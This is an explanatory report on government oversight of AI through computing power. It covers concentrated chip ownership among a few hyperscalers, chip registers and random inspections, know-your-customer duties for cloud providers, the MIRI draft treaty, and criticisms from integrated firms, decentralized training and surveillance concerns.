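# Concentrated Buying of AI Chips and Government Oversight of AI Through Computing Power

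## AI accelerators, their buyers and oversight based on computing power

Compute-based oversight is a government's use of chips and data centers to observe AI development, set conditions on it or stop it. "Compute" means computing power, either as a stock of chips or as the amount of calculation done with them. Developers of advanced AI need very large numbers of specialized processors, which are expensive, fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the AI compute in its count at the end of 2025. A government that wants to follow or influence AI development could therefore start with a few firms.

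*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large installations are hard to hide. A chip's holder can keep others from using it, and capacity taken up by one user is unavailable to others. Officials can count chips and look up their rated speed. A few firms also control several steps of the supply chain. Data, algorithms and finished models, by contrast, are information, which anyone can copy almost for free once it is published. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), calls it healthy for readers to suspect bias for that reason.

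### What accelerators do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for video games. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Current AI models are neural networks, which are essentially very long lists of numbers called weights. To produce an output, a computer multiplies the weights with an input and adds the results. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does a few at a time. Nvidia's GPUs use tens of thousands of computing cores to do this, according to the *Business* section of Nvidia's annual filing.

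Developers train a model by running it over huge amounts of data and changing the weights a little after each batch to reduce its errors. They measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has a rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A single H100 would therefore need more than 3,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 20,000 of them, sharing the work perfectly, would need about 58 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The chips need very fast links between them to limit this waiting. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling.

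Developers use more chips than they used to because their demand for computing power has grown faster than the chips have improved. Between 2010 and early 2023, the computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the amount a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters.

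Running one copy of a finished large model, which engineers call inference, takes perhaps a few dozen chips, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, but a popular service runs many copies around the clock. In 2025, OpenAI's computing power went about equally to inference and to research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and development took the larger share, most of which went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. An official who looked only for a single very large training run would have missed most of OpenAI's computing that year.

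Because chips differ in speed, researchers compare stocks of them by converting each to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power, rather than by counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for memory, bandwidth or software quality, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Epoch AI put the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI used about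 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

### From a design to rented computing time

A chip passes through many firms before an AI developer uses it, and each firm keeps records of its own part.

Nvidia designs its GPUs and outsources their manufacture. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company lists outside suppliers for every phase from wafer to finished product. Some large technology firms also design accelerators, known as custom chips, for their own data centers, usually with a design partner and an outside manufacturer. Google and Amazon have the largest custom chip programs, and Meta and Microsoft have smaller ones. The designer knows what the chip can do and how many it has ordered. Nvidia also has sales records that cover many buyers. A custom chip that stays within the firm generates no such records, so the firm, its partner and its suppliers are the ones who know the volume.

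A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs by printing circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia uses Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. Foundries depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Taiwan accounts for 92% of leading-edge chip fabrication, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the supply chain. A foundry's order books show how many wafers each designer bought, which gives an upper limit on the number of chips that can exist.

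An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the whole market. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one unit, and TSMC does about 90% of this work. An auditor can compare the designer's own count with two independent figures, memory orders and packaging orders, but neither figure shows who eventually uses the accelerators.

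Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test Nvidia's final products. Server makers build the chips into complete machines, either under their own brand (original equipment manufacturers, or OEMs) or to a customer's design (original design manufacturers, or ODMs). A machine can fill a whole cabinet, like the liquid-cooled system in Nvidia's Blackwell generation that connects 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors; Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, was in full production by August 2026, according to Nvidia (2026). A server maker knows which chips went into each machine and where it shipped the machine.

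The firm that buys chips from Nvidia is often not the end user, the firm that runs them. Nvidia's direct customers are the firms it invoices. They include distributors, server makers, system integrators, cloud companies and AI developers, according to *Segment Information*, part of Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2026. The end user may be two or three transactions further on. Invoices alone don't show where the chips end up, and Nvidia itself has to estimate this. In the same accounts, it estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

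The chips are installed weeks or months after delivery. The buyer needs a building, cooling, network equipment and a power connection, and the whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The owner has an inventory of the machines, and planning authorities and the electricity supplier have files on the site. Most of the installed computing capacity belongs to hyperscalers, the largest data center operators, here meaning Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI notes that joint ventures and outside investors own part of some sites that carry a single technology company's name.

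The last stage is rental. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds and re-rents it to its own customers, so the company that has the machines can be different from the one that has the customer contract. Heim and colleagues explain that a data center operator can see how many chips a customer uses, what type they are, when they are used and how much internet traffic there is. Ordinarily, only the developer knows what the computation was for.

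An integrated firm controls more than one stage of AI production, such as chip design, data centers and models. Google is the clearest case. It designs TPUs, owns the data centers that hold them, trains its Gemini models there and rents some of the TPUs to other companies.

### Knowing, setting conditions and cutting off

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. These categories include measures such as subsidized computing time for universities, so a narrower division is more useful for a government concerned with oversight. Such a government may want to know where compute is and who uses it, attach conditions to it, or cut it off, and it can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

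Officials need sales and site records to know where chips are. They also need operators' customer records to know who uses the chips, because so much AI development takes place on rented machines. Even a complete list of sites doesn't show how an integrated firm divides its chips internally. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders are unsure how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Collecting this information requires fairly modest legal powers: a duty to report, a penalty for false reports, and a right to inspect sites or to compare a firm's figures with those of its suppliers.

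To impose conditions on a firm, a government must either have something to grant or withhold, such as an export license, a building permit or a public contract, or pass a law that binds every owner above a certain size. It must also be able to tell whether the firm complies, and the information it needs depends on the condition. A rule that chips stay at a named site requires location verification, a check that an installed chip is where its owner claims. A ban on renting to certain companies requires a know-your-customer check, in which the cloud provider establishes who its customer is and who controls it. If the condition concerns the work itself, such as safety tests before a large training run, sales and site records help little, and the official needs facts from the operator or the developer. A chipmaker can refuse delivery, but once the machines are running, the firm that possesses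 them decides who may use them.

Cutting off compute can mean stopping the supply of new chips or shutting down machines already in use. The US export rules of October 2022 restricted new supply by barring sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organizations, but chips already in China kept running. An operator can cut off installed machines much faster, by closing a customer's account or, more crudely, by disconnecting the network or the power. To require this, a government needs a legally binding order, an operator within its jurisdiction, and information exact enough to identify the right machines in a building that serves many customers. If the developer owns the chips, there is no separate operator to carry out the order, so the government has to address the developer itself.

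Cutting off computing power is also more effective before training ends than after, because the finished weights are a file that can be published or stolen. A copy can then run on a small number of chips elsewhere, and Sastry and colleagues consider such copies extremely difficult to detect.

A government that wants to hold companies to reporting duties or conditions has fewer to deal with among the makers of AI chips than among the buyers. Akimitsu compares steps in the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and cloud infrastructure 1,410, while US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The cloud figure is based on revenue and is only a rough proxy for ownership of AI chips. For a US government, dealing with the makers has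 two drawbacks: TSMC and ASML are foreign companies, and neither learns what a chip computes once it is in service. The five hyperscalers are American and control the machines, and those that sell cloud services know who rents from them. Does having so few large buyers make it feasible for a government to know where the compute is and who uses it, to attach conditions to it, and to cut it off?

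## The case that a few large buyers make oversight practical

People who argue that a few large buyers make oversight practical usually start with the hardware and then turn to the buyers. Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties: AI compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

### The four properties

Compute is detectable because the data centers that house it are large. One can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, few enough for one office to keep on a list. They concede that an owner could hide machines underground or inside another industrial plant. Most large data centers also hold ordinary servers, so finding the building does not show what hardware it contains.

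Compute is excludable, meaning that a chip's holder can keep others from using it. Governments have had less success restricting information. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. A ban on copying information also tends to hold back law-abiding users while others ignore it. A hacker who breaks into a computing cluster, by contrast, loses access once the operator notices.

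Compute is quantifiable, so an official can calculate whether a cluster could complete a training run of a given size. A thousand H100s would need more than three years for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an official concerned only with runs of that size does not need to monitor their owner. Officials can't make a similar calculation for talent, another ingredient of AI, because measures such as citation counts vary by field and favor older researchers.

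Sastry and colleagues value concentration, a property of firms rather than chips, because it strengthens the other three properties. Chips are easier to detect because a count can start at the few factories that make them instead of with a search of the world's buildings. Exclusion is stronger because a buyer refused by one seller has few others to try. New suppliers cannot fill the gap soon, since the lithography machines used to make the chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Measurement is simpler because most of the stock is a few products from a few designers.

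Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, extend the point from factories to data centers, where they find concentration significant but less extreme than in chip design and fabrication. They expect a few developers to build the most capable models for as long as larger training runs keep bringing benefits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, restates the first three properties but describes concentrated manufacturing as a shrinking opportunity. For example, meters built into the chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread, and manufacturing may be less concentrated by then.

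### From few owners to few counterparties

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, as they already use airlines and banks, because cloud companies know who rents their machines. Airlines keep records of their passengers, check their identities and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules. Banks do something similar to stop money laundering. A cloud provider would help protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing they use, verify who they are and, in some cases, cut them off.

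One argument for having only a few large buyers is that their reports are easier to check. A government can compare what sellers say they sold with what buyers say they bought. If four chipmakers supply five buyers, there are at most 20 pairs of figures to compare. If they supply 400 buyers, there are up to 1,600, and some of those buyers will count differently, report late or go out of business.

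Large owners also find it easier to comply and have more to lose if they don't. Heim and colleagues note that compute providers already work under data protection law and duties to report child sexual abuse material, and that they record their customers' usage in order to bill them. Ansari rates these billing records as usable for monitoring today. A new reporting duty would therefore add to work that the firms' lawyers and engineers already do. Because the firms cannot move their buildings out of the country, a government could enforce a fine or a closure order against them, whereas a small trading company could avoid the penalty by closing and reopening under another name.

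Repeat purchases give a government leverage, because a threat to withhold the next shipment works only on a buyer that wants one. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the US government could temporarily bar further purchases by a buyer that cannot produce a chip for inspection. The paper also suggests letting a buyer import unlimited quantities after passing a single review, which saves work only if the same firms keep buying. In a later commentary on licensed exports to China, CNAS (2025) calls for continuous monitoring of approved recipients rather than a one-off check. Continuous monitoring is easier with a handful of firms than with hundreds.

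Finally, a condition on one owner can reach many users. If a license requires a cloud company to identify its large customers, the company writes the requirement into its contracts, where it applies even to customers the government doesn't know about. CNAS proposes something comparable for hardware, a contractual duty on the end user to get a US license before reselling exported chips. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, most cloud customers would notice no change, because it covers only workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which few customers can afford.

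A compute provider is most useful as an intermediary when it has no stake in what its customer is doing. Heim and colleagues recognize that many leading AI developers own their data centers or have close ties to the firms that do, and they insist that a developer must not escape the rules by labeling its usage internal. This closes the legal gap, but it doesn't give regulators an independent source of information, because a developer that uses its own data centers is still reporting on itself.

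Supporters of this view also warn of risks. Sastry and colleagues note that if a regulator collected all these reports, they would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and foreign spies. Heim and colleagues add that companies might try to capture the regulator, a risk that is no smaller when the firms are few and very rich. Their remedies include excluding small-scale computing from the rules and regularly reviewing numerical thresholds.

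### Officials who call verification easy

In 2025 two White House officials made a simpler version of the argument. David Sacks, then the administration's chief adviser on AI, told an Amazon cloud conference that AI chips sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so it was "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be", according to Alper (2025), in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made much the same point about racks and also discussed how the chips are used. He said the training runs that most deserve worry are large and "pretty easy to flag", as Combs (2025) reports in *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*, and that know-your-customer checks would keep bad actors out of the data centers.

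Both men were defending a policy of exporting more chips, and they were describing complete racks in large data centers, the easiest case. Many chips are easier to move. CNAS estimates that shipping a single GPU within a continent costs about $50. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, was more worried. A March 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office quotes him as saying that his agency catches significant smuggling but fears this is "just the tip of the iceberg".

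Kratsios's emphasis on customer checks has support among researchers. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote three of the works on compute governance discussed so far, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule on chip exports, that people can use AI chips from anywhere over a network. A chip can therefore be in an approved location while somebody on another continent uses it. Location verification cannot detect this, but a data center operator who knows its customers might.

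### A register of chips and random inspections

An inspector can confirm that a rack is where it should be only if there is a record of its assigned location. According to CNAS, a primary problem in enforcing the export rules is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for them, has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips are supposed to be. Fist and Grunewald therefore propose a central register of chip ownership.

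The register would begin at the point of sale, because few firms sell AI chips. Exporters would receive licenses almost automatically, on condition that they report their sales. Exporters of some high-performance computers already file such reports after shipment. Each entry would link a chip's identifier to its owner, and the register would also have to record whether the owner resold, lost or destroyed the chip. If everyone reported honestly, the register would show the current owner of every exported chip, even after several resales.

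Random inspections would test whether the register is accurate. Every two weeks BIS would draw identifiers at random and tell the owners to present those chips at short notice. An owner could mail the chip to the nearest of about 30 US government trade offices, where staff would check its identifier, look for tampering and use the postal receipts to confirm where the parcel came from. The deadline would be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China or Russia unnoticed. If a chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate the owner and any previous owners, or visit the site.

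The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. Suppose that *N* of the *S* chips in the register have gone missing. A single random draw hits a chip that is still in place with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, and *n* draws all do so with probability of about (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. To find at least one missing chip with probability *p*, the inspectors need

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

If 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of 1,000,000, CNAS calculates that inspectors need 229 inspections for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, or about 460 a year if they do this twice. The number of inspections depends mainly on the share of chips missing. If the stock grows to 10 million and the number worth detecting stays at 10,000, inspectors need roughly ten times as many inspections.

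CNAS estimates that the full program would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. The difference is small because most of the money would go to staff and offices. Inspections would barely disrupt data centers, which already replace 10 to 100 times as many chips because of hardware failures. The program would inspect chips at trusted cloud providers much less often and exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer. Inspecting these large buyers less often would give inspectors more time to spend elsewhere.

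The proposal covers only exported chips under US controls, so the machines that American hyperscalers run at home would stay off the register unless a separate law added them. A random draw can also pick only registered chips. Sastry and colleagues, who discuss an international version, call unregistered ones "ghost chips". They think a secret factory anywhere near the state of the art would be very hard to build, and that an existing factory would be unlikely to under-report its output. If a government suspected under-reporting, it could compare the factory's purchases of materials with its declared production or install counters on its machines.

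### An invented example

Suppose chipmakers report sales of 1,000,000 identical chips. Five owners declare 710,000 of them, a share that follows Epoch AI's estimate for the five largest owners. The other numbers in this example are invented. Another 400 owners should have the remaining 290,000 chips, or 725 each on average, so a large owner's report covers as many chips on average as the reports of about 196 small owners. An agency could send auditors to all five large owners every year to compare their inventories with invoices, electricity use and maintenance records. It couldn't do that for the 400 small owners, so nearly all its work chasing late forms, odd totals and vanished companies would concern 29% of the chips.

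Now suppose the small owners declare only 280,000 chips, 10,000 fewer than they should have. The gap is 1% of the total, but more than 3% of what the small owners should have. The agency can detect the gap from the totals alone and use sales records to look for the missing chips.

The harder case is when an owner still claims 10,000 chips that have gone elsewhere, so the totals match. If the agency samples from the whole stock, it needs CNAS's 229 inspections for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the missing chips. If audits have already cleared the five large owners, it can sample from the other 290,000 chips alone and needs about 66 inspections by the same formula. The lower number depends on the audits, because a 1.4% error in the five owners' figures would also amount to 10,000 chips, and an agency that took those figures on trust would never find it.

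A government could tolerate missing 10,000 chips if it wants to follow the leading companies, but not if it wants to be sure that nobody trains a model above a fixed size. If the chips were H100s and shared the work perfectly, they would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. The United States chose that figure as a reporting threshold in 2023, when no developer had used that much computing power to train a model. A 1% error could therefore hide a very serious project by the standards of that time, but not a rival to the largest developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used about 170 times the computing power of 10,000 H100s.

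Gaps of this size have probably already occurred. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025).

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most far-reaching use of these ideas comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level some 2025 models had already passed, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

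To enforce these limits, the draft brings nearly all AI chips under supervision. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would submit a register with the location, type and number of the chips and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed at a declared site.

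Concentration decides how the draft treats existing chips. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would become monitored facilities where they stand, provided that inspectors can secure them. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Private owners would keep their property in both cases. The timetable starts with the largest sites:

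| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time the cluster needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 days |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The times in the last column assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. For clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time the cluster could first finish a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues expect to register most of the *chips* almost at once and most of the *clusters* much later, because a few facilities hold most of the hardware. Their proposal is inconsistent about the many small clusters. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate everything above the 16-chip limit, but the appendix on implementation allows two years for the smallest clusters.

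The plan would require the United States and China to lead it together, each with a veto, and to admit each other's inspectors. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not exist. Each side would also need confidence that the other had declared everything. The researchers think intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for many undeclared sites.

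After finding the chips, inspectors would also have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. For now, Scher and colleagues rely on people stationed at the sites to do this. If inspectors could not be sure the work was permitted, the chips would have to stay off.

The plan also assumes that dangerous AI will continue to require large numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 370 chips could do in three years what takes 10,000 today. As the table shows, inspectors could cover today's dangerous clusters on the first day, but they would need months to cover the smaller ones. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, a restriction that the researchers call controversial and normally a bad idea.

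Because nobody is ready to sign such a treaty, Scher and colleagues also describe smaller steps toward it. One is a confidential yearly exchange in which the United States and China would tell each other the locations and capacities of the data centers behind their most consequential AI systems. The US government could get much of the information about American data centers from the few companies that own the largest ones.

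## The case that integrated firms and changing markets defeat it

Some opponents of compute-based oversight think large firms can hide too much, others think chip ownership will not stay concentrated, and others think no government should have this kind of power. Several of the sharpest warnings come from researchers who favor such oversight.

### Chips that never change hands

When one independent company sells to another, both keep matching records of the sale. For example, if OpenAI rents an Nvidia chip from CoreWeave, CoreWeave and the company that sold it the chip both have the invoice, and CoreWeave also bills OpenAI for using the chip. If the chip crossed a border, a customs office has an entry and perhaps a license too. An official who doubts one company's figures can ask another, which would risk prosecution by supporting a false report.

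A chip that Google designs for itself leaves fewer records than one it buys. The foundry, the memory supplier and the assembler know what they made for Google, and customs may have a record if the chips were imported. After that, Google moves the chips into its own buildings and assigns them to its own teams without invoicing anyone.

The missing bill is a serious loss because billing records are the best evidence available. Heim and colleagues' paper on cloud providers compares the records a provider could use to check on a customer. Customers can fake names and addresses. They can also disguise their power use and network traffic, though this would probably slow their computing. But the provider keeps the billing data showing which machines a customer used and for how long, so customers would find that data very difficult or impossible to alter. If the developer is also the provider, the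 company under scrutiny keeps the data itself.

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) starts from the premise that AI needs so much computing power that most developers cannot practically run their own data centers. Google and Meta do run their own, and they are among the developers a government would most want to follow. Ansari notes a related difference from banking: financial rules work through institutions that handle other people's money, but a developer using its own machines has no intermediary. Ansari also finds that the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing program all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves. None of them set up an independent technical means of checking those figures.

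A provider that is legally separate from a developer is not always an independent check on it. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Governments could enforce these rules through operating licenses or access to advanced chips. Threatening to withhold chips works less well against a company that designs its own, since the government would have to act through the foundry, which is usually abroad. Heim and colleagues also suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships. That could produce more independent records, but if it split developers from their data centers, the government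 would have more companies to deal with.

The best reply is that even an integrated firm has to get its chips from somewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from production through resale instead of searching for data centers. Roughly 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a developer could spread its chips among them without building a conspicuous new one. Scher and colleagues argue that production records could help expose even secret state projects, because these will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

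The same records would show if a firm like Google or Amazon had declared far fewer chips than its suppliers had made for it. But they would not show where the chips are now or what they are being used for.

### A market that may not stay concentrated

Oversight through five large owners works only while those five have most of the chips. Neoclouds, state-backed buyers and resellers add to the number of companies a government would have to deal with, and many have fewer lawyers and less experience with regulators than Microsoft.

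Regulation itself could speed up this change. Sastry and colleagues describe the problem as regulatory flight, in which activity moves to places with lighter rules and customers may prefer the cloud providers least able to monitor them. If know-your-customer checks apply only to the largest clouds, a customer with something to hide has a reason to rent from a smaller one. If the government extends the checks to every small provider, it again has to supervise hundreds of companies.

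Export controls can create a similar problem between countries. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up a rival's chip development, while lax ones allow evasion to continue. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the leverage from concentrated manufacturing has eroded by about 2032, and on-chip meters might not be ready by then even if work on them began in 2026.

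New training methods could spread out both the work of training and the ownership of the machines that do it. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two developments that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, a developer splits one run across several clusters. In decentralized training, a community of contributors pools its machines. Both depend on algorithms that let the machines exchange data much less often than usual. Ansari reports that the machines training one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents.

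A developer could use these methods to keep each provider's share of a run below the level at which the provider must report it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule. Ansari cites a calculation by the research institute RAND that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Decentralized training also has no single operator whom a government could order to stop.

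Heim and colleagues offer a partial answer to structuring, which is for providers to measure how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. A developer who trains part of a model with one provider and then moves to the next may never reach the reportable total with either, but the rate would show that the developer had enough machines for a very large run. The method does not catch someone who rents modest amounts of computing power from many providers at the same time, unless the providers share information.

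So far, the largest AI systems are becoming more centralized. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on a research blog, contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed. More intelligence currently requires more chips, data and power, so AI systems are growing and moving into larger data centers. The essay describes this trend with regret, which makes it useful evidence for people who want to rely on concentration. In a passage that Ansari quotes, Kryś and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the most advanced models.

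Sastry and colleagues explain how both sides can be partly right. Reaching any fixed level of capability takes less computing power every year, so more people can do it, but the computing power behind the best models has kept rising. A gradual spread of chips is therefore a bigger problem for a government that wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger than for one that mainly tracks the leading developers.

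The chips already in use raise the same difficulty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concedes that they would remain outside any system of built-in controls for a substantial period. It answers that governments need only control new chips, because the uncontrolled share will shrink. If the world's stock doubled every year, the about 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 would be an eighth of the total after three years, even if none wore out. But there would still be 15 million of them, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with each one.

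### Surveillance, entrenchment and misuse

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objects to the aim itself. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replies to a white paper that discussed licenses for developing the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, so a regulator who wants to rule out misuse must keep the public away from the models themselves and let people use them only through restricted services such as ChatGPT. The companies that have the full models, and anyone who steals a copy, would then have a large advantage over everybody else, including the government.

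Howard argues that licensing would make this worse because a newcomer would need permission before it could match the established companies. The board granting it would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and so an obvious target for capture. He also argues that the rules would fail without surveillance of personal computers, because gamers could link their GPUs over the internet to train a model together. He would instead regulate harmful uses and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

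The point about gamers is the weakest part of Howard's argument for now. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged massively decentralized training technically infeasible, and the decentralized runs that Ansari describes are far smaller than those used to train the leading models. If decentralized training reached that scale, though, a government would have to choose between monitoring private computers and giving up on control.

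Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the object of regulation is misconceived. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he describes AI as a varied set of applications that run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. He argues that governing AI capabilities as such would require "total control of distributed computing", and he prefers rules for particular applications. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2025) adds that some proposals would centralize power so much that they could backfire on their proponents.

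Mueller's argument depends on whether large AI clusters can be separated from the rest of computing, and at present they largely can. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and less than 1% of high-end chips. His objection is therefore strong against a government that wants to control every dangerous use of AI, but much weaker against one that wants to know who owns the largest clusters.

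Supporters of compute-based oversight acknowledge its dangers. Heim and colleagues write in their essay on governing compute that "some things are better ungoverned". Sastry and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly keep secret how much computing power went into their models, sometimes even from most of their own staff, because a competitor who knew the figure could estimate the cost of catching up. Cloud companies are similarly guarded about where their largest data centers are. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a mechanism for switching off chips remotely could be hijacked, and that officials with power over computing could use that power to suppress dissent. Ansari adds that governments could suppress academic and open-source research, and that countries that import chips will resist a remote switch controlled by the countries that produce them.

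Relying on a few large buyers also creates a danger, because a regulator that gets most of its information from five companies has a reason to want them to stay large and to be wary of a sixth. The five can also afford compliance costs that would burden a smaller rival.

### How far the safeguards go

The fear of mass surveillance is usually answered by exempting small users. The US executive order of 2023 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. It also called for know-your-customer checks on foreigners who rent enough computing power for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting that much would cost at least $100 million, well beyond any individual, university laboratory or start-up. Exempting users below that level therefore fully answers the concern for ordinary people.

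It becomes less secure with time. If computing keeps getting cheaper at its past rate, the $100 million run will cost about $25 million after four or five years, and the rule will cover many more businesses. Raising the threshold would spare them, but if better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years. That much computing costs little more than $1 million at the 2024 price. A regulator worried about what such models can do must then either extend the rules to universities and start-ups or accept that it cannot control them. Sastry and colleagues prefer to keep small-scale computing exempt and use the large clusters to prepare defenses before dangerous capabilities spread.

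Collecting less data helps protect privacy. Sastry and colleagues would check only direct buyers of large amounts of computing power and use information that providers already have. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Future hardware might confirm compliance with a single yes or no. Arms inspectors have a comparable technique, the information barrier, for checking a nuclear warhead without learning its design.

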